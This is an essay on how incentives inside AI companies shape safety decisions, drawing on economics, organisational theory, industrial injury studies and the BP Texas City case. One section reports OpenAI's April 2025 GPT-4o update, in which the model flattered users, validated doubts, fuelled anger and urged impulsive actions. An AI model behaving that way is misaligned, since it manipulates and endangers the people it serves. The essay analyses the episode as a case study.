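# How corporate incentives shape safety decisions inside AI companies, and how to judge a company's decision process

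## Why reasonable people can make a bad decision together

A company that builds advanced AI models has to decide which models to train, how to test them, who may use them and how much to spend on making them safe. A few senior people usually make these decisions with advice from a larger group, and outsiders learn the result afterwards or not at all. Even if everyone involved acts sensibly given their own goals and information, the company can still release a model that it should have held back.

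### The decisions and the people who take them

The process begins with a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. This is a large financial risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing comes next, and somebody has to choose which dangerous abilities to look for, how long to look and what result would stop the project. The next step is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model, before or without public release. To be released publicly, the model must pass a release gate, where named people must approve it for wider use.

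Every engineer, chip and week that goes to safeguards is unavailable for other work. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The estimate is rough, but the imbalance it describes is easy to see.

Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these deployment decisions.

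The chief executive often makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this is written into the safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage, under which the chief executive or someone they appoint makes every go/no-go decision, accepts any remaining risk and finds the resources for safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The assessment gave OpenAI 75 per cent for the clarity of its decision protocol and zero on whether it has a management-level risk committee.

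Under the chief executive, product heads are responsible for sales and launch dates, research heads for the next gain in capability, and safety staff for tests and safeguards. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them, but they mostly see what management shows them. Investors supply the money and expect a return. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, may soon have a role too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) separates "direction-setting", the choice of research questions and experiments, from "authorization", the go/no-go decision, and warns that companies may begin to hand both to AI agents. Reviewers could find flawed judgement harder to catch in these decisions than in a narrow task.

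### Three ways for the decision to go wrong

A choice is individually rational if it best serves the chooser's goals, given what the chooser knows. Such a choice need not be selfish or wise. A researcher who stays at a company she distrusts, because she expects to do more good inside than outside, is rational in this sense, and so is a salesman chasing a bonus. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more attractive to the person choosing, such as money, promotion, praise, or the wish not to let colleagues down.

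A principal-agent problem arises when one person makes decisions for another, their interests differ, and the second person cannot see everything the first does. AI companies have a chain of these problems because investors rely on directors, directors on the chief executive, and the chief executive on the heads of teams. An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who have no part in making it. Factory smoke is the standard example.

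Now take a model that is due for release on Monday, while its safety tests need another two weeks. (All the figures here are invented.)

A group can make a bad decision when one person's interest differs from the company's. For example, a product head might earn a bonus for shipping this quarter, and she may have changed jobs by the time a flaw comes to light. She says the tests completed so far are sufficient, and the chief executive, who has not read them, agrees to a launch that costs the company more than a delay would have.

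Sound individual judgements can also combine into an unsound decision. For example, three specialists might each examine a different danger, correctly find a 4 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and approve the model because the company's limit for a model as a whole is 5 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one serious flaw is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent, but nobody was responsible for calculating the combined risk.

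A decision can also be good for the company but bad for outsiders. Suppose that delaying a release to run the missing tests would cost the company $30 million, and that there is a 1 per cent chance the model has a flaw those tests would find. If the model were released with the flaw, it would cost the company $1 billion and outsiders $10 billion. The company's own expected loss from skipping the tests is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it releases the model, even though the expected loss to everyone is $110 million.

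The arithmetic in that last case applies more generally. Suppose *D* is the cost of delay, *p* is the chance of a flaw that the tests would catch, *L* is the company's loss from the flaw and *H* is the harm to outsiders. The company gains by waiting only if *pL* > *D*, but the company and outsiders together gain if *p*(*L* + *H*) > *D*. When *p* is between *D*/(*L* + *H*) and *D*/*L*, the company's best choice is therefore bad for the group as a whole. With the figures above, that range is about 0.3 to 3 per cent. Better information does not help, because the choice does not result from a mistake.

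Identifying which fault is present matters because fixing one can make another worse. If the product head receives shares instead of the bonus, her interests move closer to the company's, but she will also more reliably carry out a company decision that harms outsiders.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes a strong version of this argument: an AI company may act irresponsibly even if all its employees are good people, without anyone inside arranging it. The basic mechanism it describes is salary, which overrides a person's preference for staying at home and, if large enough, may also override a reluctance to gamble with the world. But the post concedes that taking such money is morally questionable and that the offer might not work on everybody, so pay alone cannot support the claim about good people. The other two faults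 support it better, since the three specialists above did nothing wrong.

### Why the market does not correct it

Bengio and colleagues describe the harm to outsiders as a market failure, because the cost of developing a product leaves out some of the harm it does to society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, as many harms from AI are. Their example is a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't recorded in anyone's accounts.

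Courts could in principle make the company pay for the harm, but an injured person may be unable to trace it to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the firm that deployed it and the user. Much of what developers know about failures in training and internal tests never becomes public. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

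This account explains which way the pressure pushes but not how strong it is. The same review also contains counterevidence. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. Evidence that these measures work over the long term is limited. Still, companies do sometimes bear the cost of safety measures, so the useful question is when they stop.

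### Where the idea comes from

A dispute over playgrounds in Milwaukee did much to shape the study of how organisations actually make decisions. In 1934–35, the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's recreation grounds. The two managers agreed on the programme's aims and did not seem to be seeking more power for themselves, yet they argued continually over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled wondering why they did not balance the returns on the two activities, as his economics books suggested. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns, and because one manager saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city while the other saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

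Simon called this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect an organisation's goal with particular actions, they judge decisions by some nearer goal that they can connect. He and a colleague, Dearborn, later found the same thing when executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. "A safe and successful release" is the kind of goal that people in different departments would replace with different nearer goals.

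In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon described the "economic man" that economists had assumed as someone who knows his circumstances well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon's alternative was bounded rationality. People have to search for options, they foresee consequences poorly, and they stop at the first option that meets their level of aspiration. He called this satisficing. The level of aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. A team that is short of time may therefore accept a safeguard it would have refused with more time, even though nobody decided to lower the standard.

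Simon's two managers shared a purpose. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), dropped that assumption and treated the firm as a coalition whose members want different things. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their premise: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Members of the coalition win one another's support with money, authority and, very often, commitments about policy. In an AI company, the head of safety might back a launch in return for a promise of more computing power. Members also slant the information they share to steer decisions, and their listeners learn to discount what they hear, so they may discount a sincere alarm too.

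According to Gibbons, researchers in Simon's tradition ask why organisations are more rational than their members, while those in March's ask why they are less rational. Gibbons thinks both happen, and finds March's question more useful for real organisations. Either way, the intelligence and honesty of a company's staff are poor evidence about the quality of its decisions.

The best-known application concerns a government. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the blockade in three ways. The rational policy model treats the government as one person choosing the best means to its ends. In the organizational process model, an action is the output of large organisations following their routines. In the bureaucratic politics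 model, it results from bargaining among officials with different responsibilities. Allison compared the problem to watching a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves will assume there is a single player, but the pieces may belong to several departments that each move by habit, or to several players who bargain over every move.

Kennedy's decision against an air strike shows why the extra models are useful. He and most of his advisers at first wanted a limited, "surgical" strike on the missiles. The Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and it proposed extensive bombing that might take 500 sorties. Its planners dismissed the smaller strike because they had classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly on moral grounds and partly because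 he believed the limited strike could not work.

### What each model predicts for a late release

Allison wrote about national governments, but his general propositions also apply to an AI company facing a launch deadline.

If the company behaves as one rational actor, it delays a release when the missing tests are worth more to it than what it loses by waiting. It delays longer for a riskier model and changes its plan when the facts change. An assessor should then be able to find a written comparison of the options, including delay.

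An organisation that follows its routines will release the model if it released the last one in the same condition. Allison argues that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today, and that organisations continue programmes well past the point where the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The marketing team keeps preparing the announcement. The safety team runs the tests it already has, even if the model's new abilities call for different ones. Leaders can choose only from what their staff have prepared, as the Russian tsar found in 1914, when his army could mobilise fully or not at all. If nobody has built the means to release a model to a small group first, the leaders can only choose on Monday between releasing it to everyone and not releasing it.

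When people reach a decision by bargaining, the result depends on who takes part. Allison uses the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit", so the product head will sincerely favour Monday and the safety head will just as sincerely favour waiting. The likely outcome is a compromise that nobody proposed, such as a release on Monday with one feature switched off and a promise to finish the tests afterwards. Allison also remarks that an uncertain player loses to others who are sure, which puts safety staff at a disadvantage because they often have to report honestly that they do not know yet.

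These predictions differ enough to check against a series of releases. If riskier releases get longer testing, the company looks like a rational actor. If testing takes the same time whatever the risk, routine is the better explanation. If the length of testing changes when a forceful executive arrives or leaves, bargaining is the better explanation.

Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper and argued that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved the conceptual problems of the first edition. The bargaining model is also easy to misuse, because an inventive analyst can find a bargain behind almost any result. Evidence for it is hard to get because, as Allison warned, documents tend to obscure the bargaining, each participant knows only a small piece of the story,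 and memories soon become distorted. An assessor using this model therefore has to interview people early.

### Who has to judge the process

Directors, auditors, outside evaluators, regulators and journalists all have reason to ask how an AI company reached a decision. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to that list, along with the hospitals, banks, courts and insurers that use the models. It finds no single centre of control over the most advanced AI. It recommends that companies publish a decision register for every release, which they could do without anyone's permission.

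These judges have little information. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, however, that some regulators, including the European Commission, require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. A clean record is a weak substitute for such reasons, because with the 1 per cent risk in the example above, 99 out of 100 rushed releases would turn out fine.

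The process is easiest to examine in the order in which a decision passes through it. The examination starts with what earns each decision-maker money and praise, including the limited liability that caps shareholders' losses, and then turns to how the company sets its spending on safety. It goes on to how a warning travels from an engineer to the chief executive, how separate judgements become one approval, and how each release compares with the standard set before it. The last topics are rivals and the people who can overrule the executives. OpenAI's conduct from May to September 2026 then provides a full case to assess. Choosing among repairs makes sense only after a diagnosis, and the options include audit laws and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

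## Listing what each decision-maker is paid and praised for

The people who decide on a release usually have reasons to want a particular answer before they see any test results. An assessor can list these reasons in a table, with a row for each person who can influence the decision. Here is one for an invented company.

| Person | Gains if the model ships now | Loses if it ships and does harm | Loses by delaying it |
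|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Higher share value, easier fundraising, public credit | Some or all of her share value, perhaps her job | Revenue and investors' confidence |
| Product head | This quarter's bonus, a case for promotion | Little, if she has changed jobs by then | The bonus |
| Research head | Credit for a leading model | Some standing among colleagues | The chance to publish first |
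| Safety head | Colleagues' goodwill | Blame for having approved it | Goodwill, if colleagues come to see her as an obstacle |
| Outside director | A smooth relationship with management | Reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | Friction with the chief executive |
| Investor | A higher valuation | At most the money invested | An earlier return |

Salary belongs in the table only if the decision could change it. Equity (shares or rights to shares) usually matters more, as do promotion, standing and blame. Most of the figures come from the bonus plan, the share grants and the dates when staff may sell their shares. For the rest, the assessor has to ask who was promoted last year and why, who was blamed for the last delay, and who was blamed for the last bad release. Timing matters as much as amount, because people give more weight to a bonus next month than to a scandal in five years.

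### One executive's arithmetic

A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. Waiting for a fix would cost the company $20 billion. Releasing the model now carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so waiting is better for everyone taken together.

Limited liability lowers the company's expected loss from a disaster. Under this rule of company law, investors can lose the value of their shares, but victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. The rule encourages investment, since few people would buy shares in a company they do not run if its debts could ruin them. But after a $50 trillion disaster, victims could collect at most $1 trillion from the company, or two cents on the dollar. With a 0.1 per cent chance of that disaster, the company's expected loss is $1 billion, while releasing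 avoids a $20 billion cost.

An executive who owns 0.5 per cent of the shares faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If the company releases now, she gains $100 million and takes on an expected loss of $5 million.

Even if a court traced all the damage to the release, it could not collect more money than the company had. Releasing is therefore the best choice for the company but bad for everyone together when the risk is between about 0.04 per cent and 2 per cent. Above 2 per cent, shareholders gain from waiting.

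Giving the executive more shares would not help, because it multiplies her gain and her expected loss equally and leaves the ratio at twenty to one. The timing of her sales does change the ratio. If she can sell four-fifths of her shares after the launch but before a flaw is likely to show, her expected loss falls to $1 million, while the share price already reflects most of her gain. Deferred pay, liability rules and insurance are meant to change what decision-makers stand to gain or lose, and customers who pay for safety can change it too.

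The example rests on convenient assumptions: the fix removes the danger completely, the delay does customers no harm, and the executive cares only about money, although she and her family could be among the victims of a disaster that large. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why caring about more than money may not be enough to stop her. In one of its examples, a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his current model will be the one that threatens humanity. He values humanity's future a great deal, but not ten times more than his career, and calling off the project would badly damage that career. If it would end his career, he would have to value humanity's future more than a hundred times as highly before stopping made sense to him. AI Impacts adds that the case for stopping is weaker still if he expects somebody else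 to build the model anyway.

### Managers who watch today's share price

In the trillion-dollar example, the executive serves the shareholders well and harms everyone else. Executives can also harm the shareholders, by favouring results now over larger results later. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers will inflate current profits in this way even when investors see through it completely. Economists had doubted that such short-termism could last in a well-informed stock market, because investors would mark the shares down.

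In his model, a manager will sell a fraction π of her shares at today's price and keep the rest. Investors see the company's earnings but cannot tell lasting success from luck, so they take good earnings this year as partial evidence of good earnings later. The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by neglecting customers whose loyalty would have increased later earnings. Investors cannot observe this borrowing directly, and the more she borrows, the more valuable the projects she has to sacrifice.

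She stops when the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs the company this much next year:

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/*r*]

Here *b* is the amount borrowed, *r* is the annual return that investors require, and α₀ is the weight they give this year's earnings when forecasting later ones. Suppose *r* is 10 per cent. A manager who never sells her shares gives up $1.10 next year for the last dollar she borrows now, which is the right price at that return. If she plans to sell only a tenth of her shares, and α₀ is 0.5, she gives up about $1.83.

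Investors expect her to do this and discount the earnings accordingly. She still has a reason to do it, because they would discount honest earnings too. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

The model applies to spending that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary running costs. Managers are least likely to cut spending on new factories and equipment, because outsiders can easily see it in the accounts. This suggests that an AI company is more likely to cut an extra month of testing than a data centre.

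Other economists, including Michael Jensen, argued that stock market pressure mostly disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money. Stein accepts that it can, but doubts that it removes only bad projects when investors cannot see everything a manager does. His model also allows a partial exception for start-ups, because investors can learn little about their future from current earnings.

A loss-making AI company may be exempt in the same way. Its investors still have to judge it by some measure, perhaps its number of users or its place in a ranking of models, and the argument applies to that measure too. Aghion and Stein (2008) study how investors shift their attention between a firm's growth and its profit margins, and describe the firm's choice between the two as a multitask problem.

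### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A multitask problem arises when rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics worried that they would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests left out.

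Now replace the teacher with an engineer who divides her effort between product features, which her employer can count, and safety, which it cannot. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured output. The best bonus for the employer is

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + ρσ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on features and on safety, respectively. The *C* terms describe how the burden of effort on the engineer grows as she does more of each task. Their ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of safety effort she drops for each extra unit of effort she puts into features. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra features minus the value of the safety work they displace. The denominator reduces the bonus further if output is a noisy measure of effort (σ₁²) and the engineer dislikes risk (ρ), because she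 then wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth $100 on features and $150 on safety, the engineer puts half a unit less effort into safety for each extra unit on features, and effort on features can be measured perfectly. The best bonus for features is then $25 per unit, which is the $100 gained minus the $75 of safety lost. An employer who forgot about safety would offer $100. If safety effort were worth $200 a unit, the best bonus would be zero, even though the employer wants features and can measure the effort perfectly.

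Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that a fixed wage with no bonus is best when work is worthless without its unmeasured part, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Suppose an engineer will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between features and unmeasured safety work. The value of her week is the hours on features multiplied by the hours on safety. If her manager asks for an even split, the week is worth 20 × 20, or 400. If the manager offers even a small bonus for features, she moves all her time there. She may now work 45 hours, but the week is worth 45 × 0, or nothing.

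The fixed wage works only because the model assumes that people do some work willingly, up to a limit, without a reward. That seems a fair description of many engineers, but an assessor should check it, because a fixed wage will not lead to safety work if nobody at the company cares about safety.

Fast-food restaurants provide some evidence for the theory. At chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, franchise holders paid the company at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants did nearly the same job but typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Franchise holders own the long-term value of their restaurants and so have a reason to look after it, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack.

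In the same model, an employer does better to put measurable tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks in another, with weak ones. A separate safety team on fixed pay is an example. This works less well where the tasks cannot be separated, as when an engineer's choice of training data affects both an AI model's abilities and its safety. An employer can also use rules in place of rewards. A rule that no product is released until its tests are finished limits what the product head can do to earn her bonus, and it doesn't require anyone to measure safety.

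Steven Kerr, a management scholar, had described the general problem without mathematics in 1975. In the updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The pretending matters for safety because a company that pays for completed safety reviews will get some empty ones.

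Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that in some conditions a gap between what they reward and what they say they hope for is a sophisticated way to do so. An AI company may therefore be able to defend paying its product team for speed, but only if someone else has both the power and a reason to slow that team down.

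Safety work has a further disadvantage because people rarely get credit for preventing problems. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) starts from the puzzle that managers have more and more tools for improving operations, yet most attempts to use them fail to produce significant results. The lack of credit helps explain the last column of the table. Someone who held back a thousand models like the one in the trillion-dollar example would prevent one disaster on average, but nobody could tell which delay had prevented it, and colleagues would remember a thousand delays that cost $20 billion each. An assessor can ask whether the company has ever promoted or publicly thanked someone for a delay that uncovered no problem.

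### What injury records show

American employers must record workplace injuries, so researchers can check whether financial pressure makes workplaces less safe. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that just manage to meet a forecast are more likely to have strained to do it.

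According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, which describes data from 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met their forecasts, against one in 27 at the others. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a company narrowly met its forecast than in other periods.

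Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Magelssen (2017), in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, quotes Ozel's view that people made to work harder may inadvertently ignore safety procedures. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where companies did a lot of government business, and where injuries raised the employer's insurance costs. This association cannot prove what managers were thinking. But if they were trading safety against profit, we would expect the link to be weaker where injuries cost the employer more, and that pattern is hard to explain by bad luck.

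In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied whether workers are injured more often when companies are short of money. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) relative to its assets, injuries the next year were higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. Because debt might only be a sign of another cause, such as bad management or dangerous machinery, they also examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. The results were broadly similar for all three, with fewer injuries after companies gained cash and more after they lost it.

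Cutting safety did not appear to benefit the owners either. A company's value was 6.1 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation in its injury rate, although Cohn and Wardlaw cannot rule out other explanations. They suggest that safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to quantify. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) identifies lenders as another source of pressure, reporting that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control.

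Evidence from mining suggests that having plenty of money doesn't protect a company from these pressures. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations in American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose. Extra cash by itself made the mines safer, but higher prices also made each hour of lost production more expensive, and that effect was stronger. The leading AI companies look more like a mine in a boom than a factory short of cash. They can afford the tests, but the time the tests take is extremely valuable to them.

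Investors' attention can also work in favour of safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. These companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract and to discuss safety on earnings calls. So the analysts whose forecasts create the pressure also seem to monitor safety, at least when the harm appears in official statistics.

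These figures don't measure the size of the effect at an AI company. Injuries are common and fall on workers, who can join a union or demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and those pressures weakened the effect in these studies. They would mostly be missing for the worst harms from AI, which would be rare and would fall largely on people without that influence over the company.

### Texas City and the wrong measure

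In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries.

The panel's 2007 report centered on the distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, which happen often enough for a company to track their rate. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once. BP had tracked personal injuries, and the panel found that the company had mistaken an improving injury rate for evidence that process safety was acceptable too.

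The managers had set a safety target and were meeting it, which made the neglect of the other hazards harder to notice. This is the multitask problem within safety. It is also a reason for caution about the injury studies, because an injury rate can fall while the chance of an explosion rises. When an AI company reports that its safety scores have improved, an assessor needs to know which dangers the scores cover and whether anyone's bonus depends on them.

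### The sycophancy release

OpenAI made a comparable mistake with ChatGPT, which it describes in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional reliance on the product.

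Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure only part of how well the model does its job. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new score, along with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

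The review before release had a similar bias. Automated tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each OpenAI model before launch reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

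OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few testers. It launched because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving, and OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI admitted in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By the company's count, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small misjudgement about its personality reached a great many people.

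The account fits the multitask problem closely, but it does not show that money decided the matter. OpenAI does not mention anyone's bonus or a launch deadline. A reasonable manager with no financial stake might also have trusted a test on real users over a colleague's vague discomfort. The quick reversal also counts in the company's favor, although by then keeping the update would have hurt the company.

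OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. An assessor could check that promise by looking for a later model that the company held back because testers disliked it, even though users liked it.

### Sincere belief and selection

An executive may also release a risky model because she believes it is safe. In the trillion-dollar example, shareholders gain from a release whenever the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent. An executive who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and is thinking of her shares will release the model, and so will one who puts it at one in a million and is thinking of the patients it might help. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about an executive's motives from the release alone.

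Selection can produce such confidence even if pay has not influenced anyone's judgement. Suppose five equally able researchers put the chance of disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and only those who put it below 2 per cent are willing to join the company. The middle estimate is 1 per cent among all five but 0.1 per cent among the three who join, though nobody has lied or changed her mind. Investors who prefer confident founders, and boards that prefer confident chief executives, would strengthen the effect.

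To separate belief from incentives, an assessor can look for cases where one changed and the other did not. If rewards drive the decisions, testing should get shorter before a bonus date, a share sale or a funding round, even when the models are no safer. The injury figures roughly fit this pattern, since injuries were higher in periods when a company barely met analysts' forecasts, and managers' beliefs about workplace dangers are unlikely to have changed with those forecasts. If belief drives the decisions, they should change with the evidence even when the rewards stay the same. The simplest check is to have executives write down a probability before a test, and the result that would change their minds, then see what they do if that result occurs.

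Another way to check whether an executive believes her own risk estimate is to ask her to sign a contract that would cost her $1 billion after a disaster. If she believes the risk is one in a million, she should hardly mind signing, because the expected cost to her is $1,000. If she believes it is 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is $1 million. Her refusal would prove little, since she may fear taking the blame for somebody else's mistake, but her agreeing to sign would be good evidence that she is sincere.

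If people already held their present views when they joined, selection is a more likely explanation than incentives. If their risk estimates fell after the company granted them shares, incentives become more plausible, though they may also have learned something reassuring at work. Comparing their estimates with those of outside experts who have seen the same test results can help distinguish between these two explanations. Former employees who resigned in protest are a less neutral comparison, because the most worried people are the most likely to leave.

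The answer determines which remedy could work. If a chief executive would have released the model without any financial reward, new pay terms will not change her decision. Her directors would do better to find someone with a different estimate, show that person the same test results, and listen to both before the launch.

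## Examining how the company decides what to spend

Managers decide how much computing power to buy and which teams may use it months or years before a model comes up for release. These choices affect how much revenue the company will need later and whether its safety staff can run the tests they want. They are easier to check than most decisions, because contracts are dated and data-centre logs record who used the chips.

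### Copying a rival's investment

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argue that a manager may copy someone else's investment, even when her own information is against it, to protect her reputation. Directors cannot see how able a manager is, so they judge her by her results and by whether other managers made the same choice. Able managers tend to rely on the same evidence, so when it misleads them they make the same mistake. Directors are therefore more likely to put a manager's failure down to bad luck, rather than incompetence, if other managers failed in the same way.

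Suppose two rival companies are each considering a $10 billion data centre that will bring in $18 billion if demand for AI is strong and nothing if it is weak. Strong and weak demand start out equally likely. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half. The able managers all see the same evidence, which is correct 80 per cent of the time, and the others do no better than chance.

The first manager sees a good sign and invests. The sign raises the chance of strong demand to 65 per cent, which makes the data centre worth $11.7 billion on average, so the investment is sound. The second manager then sees a bad sign. The two signs cancel out, and the chance falls back to 50 per cent. The data centre is then worth only $9 billion on average to her company, so she should decline.

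Her reputation gives her a reason to invest anyway. If directors assume that each manager acted on what she saw, they should put these chances on the second manager being able:

| Her choice | Demand proves strong | Demand proves weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like her rival | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Copying costs her shareholders $1 billion on average but greatly improves her expected standing. Directors may eventually realise that she would copy her rival whatever evidence she saw. They then learn nothing about her ability from her investment, and go back to thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she is able. But if they would still take a refusal to invest as a sign that she had seen bad evidence, refusing would lower their estimate to 33 per cent, so she keeps copying.

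The result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If they erred independently, either choice would leave her at 45 per cent on average in this example, so she would have no reason to copy. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment that herding can also arise without shared mistakes under more general conditions. The basic model also assumes that she cares only about her reputation, but a manager who loses her own money when an investment fails has some reason to decline it.

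### When underinvesting really is the greater risk

Executives at the largest technology companies have said they would rather spend too much on AI than too little. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly.

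Herding would produce statements like these, but so would an ordinary cost calculation. Suppose each unit of idle capacity costs a company $1, and each unit it lacks costs it $3 in lost profit. The company should keep building until the chance of running short falls to 25 per cent, which means it should expect idle capacity three times out of four. Pichai gave a reason of this kind when he said Alphabet could find other uses for spare infrastructure.

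Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has direct evidence of what it costs to have too little computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

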